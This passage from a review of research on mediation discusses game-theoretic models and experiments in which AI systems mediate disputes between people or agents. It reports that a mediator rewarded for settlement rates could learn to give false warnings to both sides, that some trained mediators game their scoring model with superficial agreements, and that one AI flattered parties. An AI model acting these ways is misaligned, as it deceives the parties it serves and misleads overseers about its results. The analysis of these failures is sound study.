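A third party can't mediate unless both sides accept it. In *Who Mediates?*, Bercovitch and Schneider (2000) reasoned that third parties who want to be chosen as mediators should move toward a neutral position. They also acknowledged that power and influence make a mediator attractive, and during the Cold War the United States mediated more often than any other state.

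In the example with demands of 80 and 50, the opponent has no reason to refuse a mediator who favours A, because honest reports never leave it worse off. It does have a reason if A starts out more cautious. Suppose A thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that the opponent is soft. Without a mediator, A demands 50 and the talks never fail. In one case out of seven, a mediator with the same two possible findings would find that the opponent is probably soft, and A would raise its demand to 80. The talks would then fail about 1.4 per cent of the time overall, and the mediation could only leave the opponent worse off.

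Kydd (2002), an earlier draft of Kydd's article, finds a similar range of cases in which honest mediation makes war more likely. It also examines whether the opponent can refuse mediation. If only soft opponents refuse, refusing shows that they are soft, and A will demand more from them. All opponents may therefore accept the mediator if everyone takes refusal as a sign of weakness, but none would accept if people took it as a sign of strength. How people interpret refusal depends on custom, and Kydd suggests that societies have reason to encourage seeing it as weakness because mediation usually does more good than harm.

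Salamanca adds that when the conflict of interests is very severe, mediation would hurt a party whatever its secret. The party can say so openly and refuse, and the other side has no reason to infer anything about the secret from the refusal.

Kim and Lee (2024), in *Biased Mediation*, also let the parties choose. In their model, parties who are uncertain enough about each other accept a biased mediator as long as the bias isn't too strong. The mediator gives the side it favours a larger share and the other side a better chance of a peaceful settlement. Once accepted, such a mediator is as good at preventing conflict as an unbiased one.

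People may not choose mediators as these models predict. *Toward an Understanding of Optimal Mediation Choice* (Kim and Lim, 2026) reports the first systematic laboratory test of how a party with private information chooses a mediator. In the game it uses, theory predicts that weak and strong parties will both choose the mediator that strong parties prefer, even though another mediator offers a higher overall chance of peace. Participants understood that their choice could reveal whether they were strong or weak. But they did not choose the predicted mediator more often, and they saw the one that maximised the chance of peace as the better compromise.

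Software agents could follow the theory more closely than people do, or they could copy the human preference for peace. In many marketplaces, the terms of service would name the mediator before any dispute began. Because the parties couldn't refuse that mediator, there would be no refusals to learn from, and the parties would lose their main protection against a mediator they distrust.

### What states can guarantee

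Some of the advantage of biased mediators in civil wars comes from their power to enforce a deal rather than from what they say. Rebels who give up their weapons need to know that the government won't then attack them, and a powerful ally can promise to step in if it does. *Committing to Bargain*, a dissertation from Emory University, studied states that mediated in civil wars between 1945 and 1999. Talks were more likely to begin, and to end in a deal, when the mediator was able and willing to punish a party for bargaining in bad faith.

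An AI mediator has no army, aid budget or trade to withhold, so evidence that depends on such powers is of little use in predicting what it could achieve. That probably includes much of Svensson's result on government-biased mediators. A mediator that could punish parties for refusing its terms would be close to an arbitrator. *Third-Party Conflict Management and the Willingness to Make Concessions* concludes that, in disputes between states, mediation is much less able than arbitration or court rulings to solve the problem of broken promises.

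Commercial agents can have a settlement enforced by someone other than the mediator, which warring parties usually can't. If the seller in the refund dispute promises corrected labels and doesn't deliver them, the buyer can ask a court to enforce the settlement. For small sums, a marketplace could hold the money until the labels pass a check. The mediator can propose these arrangements without being either side's ally, because the court or marketplace provides the guarantee.

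### An AI rewarded for settlements

Kydd's argument about honesty also applies outside war, whenever a mediator gains from a settlement and a party can't check what the mediator says. It therefore applies directly to an AI whose developer trains it to raise the settlement rate. Such an AI wouldn't have to plan any deception. Training strengthens whatever outputs tend to come before a reward, and when agents believe the mediator, "your opponent won't yield" is followed by settlement more often than the truth is.

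Agents that reason like A in the example ignore the mediator, so it gives them no useful information. If the agents believe the mediator, A demands 50 every time. Every dispute then settles, but A gets 50, compared with an average of 65 without a mediator. A company that judged the service by its settlement rate would not see that its own agent was losing money.

The mediator could mislead both sides. In the dataset dispute, where the buyer would accept $4,000 and the seller would pay $6,000, it might tell the seller's agent that the buyer will never take less than $5,500, and the buyer's agent that the seller will never pay more than $4,500. Both agents would make concessions and probably settle, without learning that the mediator's statements were false.

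Kydd assumes that every mediator loses something when talks fail. That is reasonable for diplomats, but operators could use an AI mediator that gained nothing from settlements and had no preference between deals. Kydd notes that someone with no interest in the listener's decision, such as a stranger asked for the time, has no reason to lie, and the same would be true of this AI. But if customers choose mediators by their settlement rates, developers will again have a reason to train for settlements.

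A developer could instead reward a mediator partly for one side's result. Suppose the mediator earns 10 per cent of what A gets, plus a bonus for each settlement. When the opponent is probably soft, telling the truth raises A's average result by 25 and the mediator's share by 2.5, but the mediator loses a tenth of the bonus on average. It will therefore tell the truth only if the bonus is below 25. The other side would need its own mediator, as in Menninga's balanced teams.

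Each of these mediators would also need to know something about the side it doesn't favour. Kydd thinks this is why good mediators are rare. Haig's long association with British officials helped him judge what the British would do, but it also made him useless to Argentina. Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels argue in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* that diplomats who know the combatants well are harder to mislead and more effective. A marketplace could separate knowledge from loyalty by giving both mediators the same records of how similar buyers and sellers behaved.

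Reputation could also keep a neutral AI honest, though no party can detect an individual lie of this kind. If A demands 50 and the opponent accepts, nobody finds out that the opponent would have accepted a demand for 80. But in the example, an honest mediator would call the opponent tough in two cases out of seven, so over thousands of disputes, one that did so in nearly every case would stand out. An auditor could check this far more easily for an AI than for a diplomat who mediates a few wars in a career, but would first need a reliable estimate of how many opponents are tough.

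## Experiments in which an AI mediates disputes involving people

Since about 2024, researchers have tested language models as mediators, and most of their favourable results concern outcomes other than settlement. People like the messages models write, angry sellers calm down a little after reading them, and parties accept the terms a model adds to a finished deal. Slightly fewer live disputes ended in impasse with an AI mediator than with no mediator, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

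### Rating messages that no disputant read

In an early test, *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes about things like noisy dogs and missing parcels. GPT-4o and a group of humans chose how to intervene in each dispute and wrote messages. Raters who didn't know which responses were the model's judged its choice of intervention better in 22 cases, equal in 9 and worse in 19. They rated its messages at least as good as the human ones in 84 per cent of cases. But the humans were the researchers and six law students, none of whom had experience in mediation, and there were no disputants to reply to the messages.

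Hale, Kim and colleagues came closer to real talks in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026). In their scenario, a buyer thinks an online seller sent the wrong basketball jersey, while the seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to agree on a refund, the two reviews and any apologies.

The researchers first had GPT-4 read finished chats between people playing these roles and rate, after each exchange, how badly a mediator was needed. On a scale of one to ten, its ratings averaged 5.5 for chats that ended in impasse and 3.2 for those that ended in settlement. Another 106 people each compared one intervention by the model with one by a human novice, and 71 of them preferred the model's.

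In a second study, human novices mediated 98 live disputes. The parties settled 81 per cent of the disputes in which the mediator intervened and 77 per cent of those in which the mediator stayed silent. The difference was not significant. The researchers then asked GPT-4o when it would have intervened. In the half of the disputes where the novice's timing was closest to the model's, 11 per cent ended in impasse, compared with 29 per cent in the other half.

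Hale and colleagues see this as a sign that a model could mediate well. A simpler explanation is that calm disputes tend to settle anyway, and the novice and the model both stay silent in them, which counts as perfect agreement. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing the reasons for intervening and leaving out disputes in which the novice never intervened. Agreement on this measure also went with fewer impasses, but that is still only a correlation.

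### An AI mediator in live disputes

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had an AI mediate the jersey dispute live. The sellers were 164 people in the United States, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a novice human mediator and some had none. After each message, a small model rated the need to intervene. If the score was above seven, a larger model, GPT-5, wrote to both sides. The human mediators worked from nearly the same instructions.

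| Mediator | Disputes | Impasses | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54% |
| Human novice | 50 | 29 | 58% |

The differences are not statistically significant. The results are consistent with the AI producing anything from about 25 percentage points fewer impasses than no mediator to 11 points more. If the true difference is the seven points observed here, researchers would need roughly 800 disputes in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. More evidence may come from *An experiment on algorithmic mediation*, a trial registered by Dinc, Kesten and Ozyurt (2026). It compares an algorithm with free bargaining and focuses on gender differences in the results.

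About half of the disputes failed, compared with one in five when two people play the same scenario without a mediator. Hale and Gratch used an AI buyer because talks usually fail when the buyer gets angry and the seller responds with more anger, and many human buyers don't show anger. Their result is therefore more relevant to a small shop dealing with a customer's agent than to two people arguing.

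The number of failed talks is striking because a seller could earn up to $3 extra for a good deal but got no bonus after an impasse, so almost any deal paid better than none. In one exchange that Hale and Gratch print, a human mediator suggests a refund if the buyer returns the jersey, and both sides are willing. But the buyer and seller then quarrel about an apology and the reviews. The seller writes that they don't negotiate with customers like this, and the buyer walks out.

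Pride seems to have prevented that deal, even though the main terms suited both sides. A mediator who helps people get past their pride may have little to offer two agents that only compare payoffs. However, the buyer that formally ended those talks was a language model, so agents may reach this kind of impasse too.

The experiment also made the mediator's job much easier than usual. Each seller divided 100 points among the issues before the dispute, and the mediator could see both sides' points. A real mediator has to learn such preferences from parties who may lie, which is the problem Myerson's rules address. Hale and Gratch's result is evidence of how well an AI uses private information, but not of whether it could have obtained that information.

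### Calmer messages and more suggested trades

The mediators differed most clearly in how often they suggested trades between issues. The AI did so at 38 per cent of its opportunities to intervene, and the human novices at 7 per cent. The AI's suggestions were also more specific. In one case it suggested either a full refund for the returned jersey, with the buyer paying the postage, or a partial refund, with both sides updating their reviews. A typical human suggestion was that both sides would have to compromise.

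Such trades can greatly increase the parties' combined points. The AI buyer valued a full refund at 57 points and keeping its bad review online at 14. Suppose a seller assigns 20 points to avoiding the refund and 60 to getting the review removed. If the seller pays the refund and the buyer removes the review, the parties get a total of 117 points from these two issues. If the seller pays nothing and the review stays, they get only 34.

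Hale and Gratch measured integrative potential by how much the two sides' priorities differed. They found that the AI's advantage over human mediators in joint gains increased with this potential, but the increase just missed statistical significance (p = .056). The increase was significant for the sellers' own points but not for the buyers'.

Even if the advantage is real, the deals themselves may not have been better. An impasse counted as zero points for both sides, so the disputes the AI mediated could have scored higher just because more of them settled. The comparison also left out the disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that the AI achieved more than the parties would have alone.

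The finding on emotion is stronger, although the effect was modest. Another model, GPT-4.1, estimated how much of each message expressed anger, fear, sadness and other emotions. The share of negative emotion in sellers' messages fell from 24 per cent just before the AI intervened to 18 per cent just after. It did not fall significantly after the human mediators' messages.

People often cool down after an angry message without any help. To account for this, Hale and Gratch had the small model mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have intervened. Negative emotion did not fall significantly after those points, so cooling down unaided probably doesn't explain the AI's effect.

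It is less certain that the sellers felt calmer. When Hale and Gratch checked a sample of GPT-4.1's ratings against human ones, the two agreed moderately well on anger but hardly at all on fear or sadness. For anger alone, the difference between the three groups was not quite significant. The AI also tended to make concrete proposals, and a seller answering a proposal will probably sound calmer than an equally angry seller answering an accusation.

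Tan and colleagues' raters marked down human messages that named very specific solutions because they thought this might overstep a mediator's role. In the live disputes, however, specific solutions set the AI apart from the novices. Hale and Gratch describe its style as closer to evaluative mediation. In the Ohio courts, more cases settled when mediators recommended a settlement, but the parties felt more pressured.

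The novice mediators in these experiments were also easy to outperform. They were online workers with a page of instructions, and their results were no better than those without a mediator. A professional might have suggested as many trades as the AI did.

### Improving a deal that already exists

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested an AI as the third party in a post-settlement settlement, Raiffa's method for improving a deal the parties have already made. In the experiment, 344 people negotiated in pairs over a web domain that a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small business owner wanted. Nearly all the pairs agreed on a price by themselves, and in one group the negotiation ended there.

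In the other group, GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and the seller separately for three minutes each. It had the text of their negotiation but not their confidential instructions, though participants could paste in any part of those instructions. A second step combined both interviews into a new proposal for both sides to accept or refuse.

Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 pairs and lowered it in the other two. They mostly added practical terms, such as when the buyer would pay, who would transfer the domain and who would cover the fees. Every proposal contained such terms, compared with 16 per cent of the same pairs' own deals.

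Participants with the AI were also more satisfied with their final deal, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.9 in the other group. They thought the deal was fairer and were happier with the process.

Older software did much worse. Yang and Nyarko describe a 1997 system that asked negotiators to score every issue in advance and then calculated better packages. Of 14 pairs who reached this stage with a deal that could be improved, three improved it. In a larger study of a similar system, published in 2016, 21 of 163 such pairs did. The older systems relied on preferences people had stated before negotiating, which had often changed by the end. Anyone who liked a suggested package also had to reopen talks with the other side. In the new experiment, the AI asked about preferences after the deal and wrote the new terms itself, so the parties only had to accept or reject them.

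Those figures measure different things. The older studies counted a deal as improved if it scored higher on the parties' stated preferences, while Yang and Nyarko counted acceptances. Their scenario assigned no points to the terms, so nobody can calculate how much the new deals were worth. Acceptance suggests that neither side expected to lose by the change, but a clause about payment dates, for example, might be worth a lot or almost nothing. Participants also knew that their bonus depended on the whole deal, "including price and other terms", which gave them a reason to accept extra terms they didn't much care about.

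The higher satisfaction is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The first group had no interview or second proposal, so participants who got both may simply have liked the attention. Those participants had also read beforehand that the AI would look for "win-win improvements". Yang and Nyarko acknowledge this problem and suggest giving the first group an activity after the negotiation too. A standard contract for selling domains would be another useful comparison, because it might supply many of the same terms without any AI.

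Public recognition or promotion came up as a possible term in 109 of the 152 interviews, but only 29 of the 105 participants who took a position on it clearly wanted it. The AI had instructions to suggest possible terms, so it probably raised this one itself in many cases. Suggesting unwanted terms does little harm when both sides can refuse them, but it would matter more if agents accepted any clause that didn't obviously hurt their principals.

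This experiment provides no evidence on whether an AI can prevent an impasse, because the intervention applied only to pairs who already had a deal. It also involved a sale between people with no grievance.

### Preparing people for mediation

In the field studies, private meetings before mediation were associated with more settlements when mediators used them to build trust, but many mediators skip them. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey in which 34 per cent of mediators in civil cases and 61 per cent in family cases had no substantive contact with the parties beforehand.

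Bergen and Kraus built an AI to do this part of the job and compared it with professional human mediators. Thirty-eight students imagined a dispute with two roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours, and each talked for about ten minutes with the AI or a professional. Trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 2.8 to 3.5 on a five-point scale with the AI and from 3.1 to 3.7 with the human. Confidence that the outcome would be good for everyone also rose in both groups. Students in neither group felt significantly more ready to understand the other side.

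The AI estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the professionals did, with a typical error 36 per cent smaller. This skill is useful to a mediator looking for trades, although the students had no reason to mislead anyone.

But the AI agreed with people too much. About 37 per cent of its messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 19 per cent of the professionals'. After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who talked to a professional rated them as less important. Parties who become more attached to their demands during preparation may be harder to settle with, even if they trust the mediator more.

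A second model reviewed every message from the AI before the student saw it. It rejected only 2.6 per cent of them, probably because each compliment looked harmless by itself. Bergen and Kraus then changed the instructions so that the AI would challenge vague answers and ask what might go wrong, and made the review stricter. In a new group of 22 students, the share of affirming messages fell to 17 per cent. Trust still rose, from 3.0 to 3.4, but the increase was no longer statistically significant. With so few students, it isn't clear whether students really trusted the tougher AI less.

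The students never negotiated with their imaginary roommates, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of preparation leads to more settlements. It does show why trust is a poor target for training a mediator. The easiest way for an AI to gain a party's trust may be to agree with that party, and it can agree with both sides if it talks to each alone.

### Whether people see an AI as neutral

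People tend to be sceptical of AI mediators at first, although an AI has no friends or nationality and so might be expected to seem more neutral than a person. *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (Park, 2026) reports an online experiment on mediation attached to a court, with 1,000 participants in South Korea. In some versions a chatbot ran the process, and in some an AI drafted the settlement proposal. Participants were strongly sceptical at first, but considerably less so after they had gone through the process and read the proposal. They judged the AI's proposals fairer and more accurate than those drafted by humans.

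That did not make people more likely to settle. ALSA's *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (2025), an earlier summary of the study for a law conference, reports that neither the chatbot nor the AI's proposals significantly changed participants' willingness to accept the terms or their satisfaction with the mediation. Park's later summary adds that participants who thought a proposal was fairer and more accurate were more willing to accept it. Both findings can be true if the AI's advantage in perceived fairness was too small to change many decisions. The same gap between fairness and acceptance appeared in the laboratory studies of biased mediators.

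Acceptance rose when a chatbot ran the process and participants were told its general rules, but explaining how a proposal applied to the particular case backfired when a human had written the proposal.

*AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* reports an experiment that separated people's view of AI from the quality of its writing. Participants read an angry online conversation followed by a facilitator's message, and were told that the message came from either an AI or a human. The wording was identical in both cases, but people rated the supposed AI lower on both warmth and competence. Those who had already encountered the AI facilitator were much less averse to it. Park found a similar change, which suggests that some of the distrust comes from unfamiliarity.

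People may also trust an AI less once it does more than pass on information. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), students who helped design an AI for team disagreements began to question its neutrality when it gave advice or challenged someone's view. They could also dismiss its challenges because it would not share responsibility for the result. The same distrust could weaken Hale and Gratch's mediator, whose main strength was suggesting trades.

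When money is at stake, people may still prefer a human. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) compared human and AI contact with debtors in an experiment with 3,514 people in eleven European countries. Participants saw the human contact as fairer and the AI contact as more efficient. A debt collector is not a mediator, and Clajus and Stricker work for a debt-collection company, but the result is a reason not to assume that people equate AI with fairness.

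A party could doubt an AI mediator and still be influenced by it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which messages about public policy changed readers' support by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labelling the messages as AI-written made no significant difference. The Program on Negotiation thinks the parties' scepticism may even have helped in the lease dispute where ChatGPT suggested $275,000, by pushing them to agree on a figure themselves.

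These findings matter for interpreting the mediation experiments because participants didn't always know they were dealing with an AI. Hale and Gratch told sellers in a debriefing which of the others had been AI. Bergen and Kraus instructed their AI not to mention that it was an AI when it introduced itself, but to admit it if asked. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* reports that people felt closer to an AI than to a human partner only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human. The calming effect in the jersey dispute might similarly shrink if sellers knew an AI was writing. Yang and Nyarko's participants knew they were talking to an AI, and most accepted its proposal.

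### What people will tell an AI

A mediator can do little if the parties won't talk, and some research suggests that people are more open with a machine because they don't expect it to judge them. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* summarises studies in which people who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid to reveal things and worried less about the impression they made. It also cites research suggesting that distrust may cancel out this effect when the stakes are high, as in healthcare.

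Other studies have found the opposite, that people share more readily with a human. In *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, people were most willing to share information with a human doctor, less willing with a doctor who used AI, and least willing with an AI alone. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* mentions an earlier experiment in which people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot. But when people talked to a robot ten times over five weeks, they gradually told it more. Most disputes are too short for a party to get used to the mediator like this.

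Embarrassment is probably a minor concern in a commercial dispute. A party hides the worst terms it would accept to protect its bargaining position, so its willingness to reveal them to a mediator depends on whether it trusts the mediator to keep them secret.

Timing also affects whether people share what they know. Yang and Nyarko describe an experiment on procurement auctions in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer would like best and could recommend it. Before the auction, when the advice could have strengthened price competition, 42 per cent of bidders recommended it. After the auction, when the price was fixed, 94 per cent of winning suppliers did. Yang and Nyarko's own AI likewise asked its questions once the price could no longer change without both sides' consent.

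Neither of the two main experiments tested the harder case, in which an AI asks for a party's limit while the amount is still being negotiated. Hale and Gratch gave their mediator the parties' preferences, and Yang and Nyarko waited until the parties had reached a deal. An agent can be told to reveal its limit to the mediator, which removes any reluctance, but its principal still risks the other side learning the figure.

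## Simulations in which an AI mediates between AI agents

Hale and Gratch had too few disputes to tell whether their AI mediator prevented impasses. Simulations avoid this limit by having language models play the disputants too, so researchers can run thousands of disputes and repeat the same dispute with and without a mediator.

Most of these simulations imitate quarrels between people, so the models act out anger, pride or a national culture. Two experiments from 2026 used agents told to pursue only their own gain, but the mediators acted on the agents' behalf rather than talking them into a settlement.

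### How a simulated mediation works

*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly typical set-up. Each dispute has a background that everyone can see and a few topics, each with a short list of possible outcomes. In the refund dispute, the topics might be the refund and the labels, and the outcomes for the refund might be nothing, half or all of the price. Each party also has a private profile covering what it wants, what happens to it if talks fail, what sort of person it is and how it divides 100 points among the topics.

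A language model plays each party, and the parties speak in turn. Before each message, the model writes a private thought to help it stay in character. At every turn, the model playing the mediator decides whether to step in, and if so writes one message. It can see the background and the conversation but not the profiles, so it has a harder job than Hale and Gratch's mediator, which could see both sides' points. The talks end when all parties say they agree, when one walks out or after 100 turns.

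Another model then reads the conversation and rates agreement on each topic from 1 to 5. Yun and colleagues convert these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and average them. Their main measure, consensus gain, is the share of the disagreement remaining without a mediator that disappears when one takes part. If the parties reach 0.4 on their own and 0.6 with a mediator, the mediator has closed 0.2 of the 0.6 gap, so the gain is 33 per cent.

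Consensus gain can exaggerate harm when the parties would nearly have agreed anyway. If agreement is 0.9 without a mediator and 0.8 with one, the gain is minus 100 per cent, although agreement is only 0.1 lower. Consensus gain also doesn't measure how often parties settle, because they can move closer on every topic and still end in impasse. It doesn't measure joint gains either, because it doesn't account for how much each topic matters to each party.

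### The same disputes with and without a mediator

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used six teaching cases from the Program on Negotiation, including one in which a drug company and a health insurer negotiate a contract for a new drug. Claude Sonnet 4 played the parties, and GPT-4.1 scored how far they agreed. Some groups of parties had instructions to accommodate each other, avoid contentious topics or compete, and others had no such instruction.

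The researchers compared two mediators, both based on GPT-4.1. One had simple instructions on when and how to speak. The other, which they call socially intelligent, looked for misunderstandings, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and poor communication, then drafted three responses and chose the best. The table shows how many percentage points the agreement score rose between the first ten turns and the last ten. Each figure is an average over 30 conversations.

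| Instruction to the parties | No mediator | Simple mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodate | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoid contentious topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| None | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Compete | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the socially intelligent mediator did 3.6 points better than the simple one. But parties with no special instruction did just as well without a mediator, and parties who avoided contentious topics did better without one. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent intervention can disrupt an agreement that is already forming. Each figure comes from 30 conversations spread over six very different cases, so these differences could also be due to chance.

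In the same study, GPT-4.1 rated how well each of the mediator's messages dealt with the problem at hand, and the researchers checked whether agreement on the topic rose faster after higher-rated messages. The two were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Competing parties often rejected even good suggestions, and a good question can temporarily lower agreement by exposing a hidden disagreement. Whatever the reason, high ratings for a mediator's messages, like those in Tan and colleagues' early test, are poor evidence that the messages help settle disputes.

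Yun and colleagues built a harder test from real conflicts in eight fields, which one model found on the web and another turned into fictional disputes. The researchers kept 40 disputes that ended in impasse all three times they were run without a mediator. They then made 14 further versions of each, for instance by adding a third party or making both parties quick to anger. Eight models each mediated all 600 versions.

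GPT-5.4-mini closed the most of the gap, 34 per cent on average, and Qwen3-30B the least, 16 per cent. The average across all mediators was 41 per cent in disputes over transactions, 19 per cent in legal disputes and 17 per cent in disputes within an organisation. In the refund dispute, which belongs to the easiest group, Qwen3-30B left the parties slightly further apart than they would have been without it. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to write the disputes but tested only its smaller version as a mediator, so the strongest models might well do better.

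Some of the gain may come from how the researchers chose the disputes. A dispute that fails half the time will fail three times in a row in one case out of eight, and it still has an even chance of settling on the fourth attempt without a mediator. Yun and colleagues' description suggests that the failed runs also served as the unmediated comparison for the original 40 disputes. If so, the mediators got credit for some disputes that would have settled anyway, which could be one reason gains were highest in those original versions. The altered versions had their own comparison runs, so the problem should be smaller there.

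The two mediators that spoke most often, Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B, had the lowest gains. They spoke at nearly a third of their opportunities, compared with less than a quarter for the two best mediators. The best time to speak depended on the dispute. When the parties were competitive or angry, messages had more effect early, before positions hardened. In disputes with three parties or a long history, messages had more effect later, when a summary was useful.

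When the parties were instructed to compete, gains fell by 19 to 64 points, depending on the mediator. Liu and colleagues found almost the opposite, that competing parties benefited most from a mediator. One study measured the rise in agreement and the other the share of the gap closed, but Yun and colleagues' finding rests on many more disputes and a better scoring method. On the same set of conversations, their scores correlated at 0.82 with those of two trained graduate students, compared with 0.37 for the method from *PROMEDIATE*.

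Liu and colleagues' own check looked more reassuring. When people judged which of two excerpts showed more agreement, their choice matched the scores in 91 per cent of cases. But each pair consisted of a high-scoring excerpt and a low-scoring one, so the method may still be too crude to detect differences of three or four points.

In *SoCRATES*, DeepSeek-V3.2 played the parties, scored the results and was one of the eight mediators. A model used as a judge may favour its own kind of writing. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked third among the mediators. When Yun and colleagues had another model score the same conversations, the average gain hardly changed and the ranking of the mediators stayed similar.

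### Agreements that leave the dispute unresolved

Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, ran over 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. In their simulation, called AgentMediation, the mediator presents the case, the parties state their claims, the mediator checks the facts and proposes a solution, everyone bargains over it, and the mediator announces final terms. A mediation succeeds only if every party accepts those terms.

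The researchers varied the instructions for how the parties should behave. The table shows the results when all parties in a dispute had the same instruction. Consensus is an outside model's rating of how far the parties agreed on the main issues, and satisfaction is how pleased the parties were with the outcome. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Instruction to all parties | Success | Consensus | Satisfaction |
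|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 71.0 | 54.8 |
| Collaborate | 99% | 76.3 | 61.1 |
| Compromise | 99% | 75.3 | 58.7 |
| Accommodate | 97% | 75.5 | 53.4 |
| Avoid conflict | 37% | 60.8 | 44.7 |
| Compete | 11% | 33.0 | 35.0 |

Parties told to be accommodating nearly always accepted the terms but were less satisfied than parties given no instruction. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus, in which parties agree outwardly while their needs go unmet. They warn that such agreements may not hold.

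The two scores measure different things, so the 22-point gap between them means little by itself. Parties told to collaborate or compromise, and those given no instruction, also had gaps of 15 to 17 points, so only about six points are specific to accommodation. Satisfaction is also hard to judge. The model's ratings agreed only moderately with those of legal experts, and the experts agreed with one another to about the same degree.

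These parties may also have given in and been less pleased because Chen and colleagues told them to put the other side's interests ahead of their own. The researchers find it encouraging that this and other results fit well-known theories in sociology, but language models were probably trained on text about those theories and may be reproducing them.

Still, the same thing could happen with agents that act for someone else. Yang and Nyarko cite research in which language models tended to concede on trades where a person would have held out. If the buyer's agent in the refund dispute accepts $4,100 too readily, the settlement will look like a success until the buyer reads it and objects. The agent may not report dissatisfaction, because the money isn't its own.

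A mediator can also cause a hollow agreement. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 972 real cases from Chinese books on mediation to simulate talks of up to 20 turns. A model decided whether each dispute was resolved. The existing models tested as mediators, most of them small or several years old, resolved between 54 and 86 per cent of the disputes.

Wei and colleagues also trained their own mediator. After it learned to imitate the mediators in the collected cases, it resolved 77 per cent of disputes. They then trained it further with a reward based on another model's rating of how completely the dispute was resolved, and its success rate rose to 91 per cent.

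But the further training hardly changed how much the mediator shifted the parties' attitudes. Parties moved up a four-step scale of readiness to settle by an average of 0.97 steps before the further training and 0.99 after it. A different model moved them up by 1.09 steps, although it resolved only 77 per cent of disputes.

Wei and colleagues found that some mediators took what they call a short cut. These mediators got the parties to a superficial agreement and ended the talks without dealing with every claim, because the scoring model counted this as a resolution. In the refund dispute, for instance, the parties might agree that the seller will "look into" the labels, and the mediator could close the case without settling the refund.

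The cause is similar to that of false warnings in Kydd's model, where a mediator that gains only from settlements has no reason to be honest. In *ProMediConv*, the mediator only needed to produce a conversation that the scoring model would accept, and it didn't need to deceive the parties to do so.

Neither AgentMediation's main results nor *ProMediConv* includes a comparison without a mediator. Success rates of 82 or 91 per cent therefore don't show how many disputes the parties would have settled by themselves.

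### What simulated people can tell us about agents

The four simulations imitate some features of human disputes that AI agents lack. The tactics in *ProMediConv*, which come from manuals for human mediators, include bringing in a party's close friend and reminding a party of a time when the other side helped them. A purchasing agent has no friends, and it owes a favour only if its principal does.

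The simulations also leave out much of what makes disputes between agents difficult. None of the simulated parties needs a principal's approval or exceeds its authority. Nobody loses money when the talks fail, and the models playing the parties receive no payment or score based on the terms they get. In *SoCRATES* and *PROMEDIATE*, the mediator speaks only in front of all the parties, so it can't hold a caucus. These two studies therefore can't test whether an AI mediator can learn the parties' private limits or help by withholding some of what it hears.

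In one respect, however, these simulations resemble disputes between agents more closely than the experiments with people do, because language models do the negotiating. A company's agent may react similarly to a mediator's proposal if it is based on a similar model, but its reaction will depend heavily on its instructions. In AgentMediation, the success rate fell from 82 per cent to 29 per cent when only one party had instructions to compete, and to 11 per cent when all did.

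The competitive parties are probably the best guide to agents with opposing principals. A company that wants the largest refund has little reason to tell its agent to put the seller first. It might tell the agent to collaborate if it expected to gain by conceding on one issue in return for another. But Chen and colleagues don't report which side got the better terms, so their results can't show whether a party does better when told to compete.

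### Handing the decision to a mediator

Game theorists also use "mediator" to mean a device that makes a player's move if the player hands over the choice. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied such devices in 2009. Players don't have to use the device and know in advance what it will do, but once they have delegated a move, they can't take it back. This arrangement therefore resembles the lease dispute in which both sides agreed in advance to accept ChatGPT's figure more than it resembles ordinary mediation.

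Suppose each agent in a dispute must decide whether to share its full records or withhold the awkward parts. Each starts with 1 point, and an agent that shares loses 1 point and gives the other side 2. If both share, each ends with 2 points, and if both withhold, each stays at 1. But whatever the other agent does, withholding leaves an agent 1 point better off than sharing, so both withhold. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same payoffs to test language models.

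The agents can now delegate to a device. If both delegate, it shares both sets of records. If only one does, it withholds that agent's records. The table shows what an agent gets from each choice.

| Agent's choice | Other agent delegates | Other agent shares | Other agent withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Share | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Withhold | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than withholding, and it is better when the other agent delegates too. Two selfish agents can therefore both delegate and get 2 points each. But the device doesn't guarantee cooperation. Both agents may withhold instead, because neither gains by being the only one to delegate.

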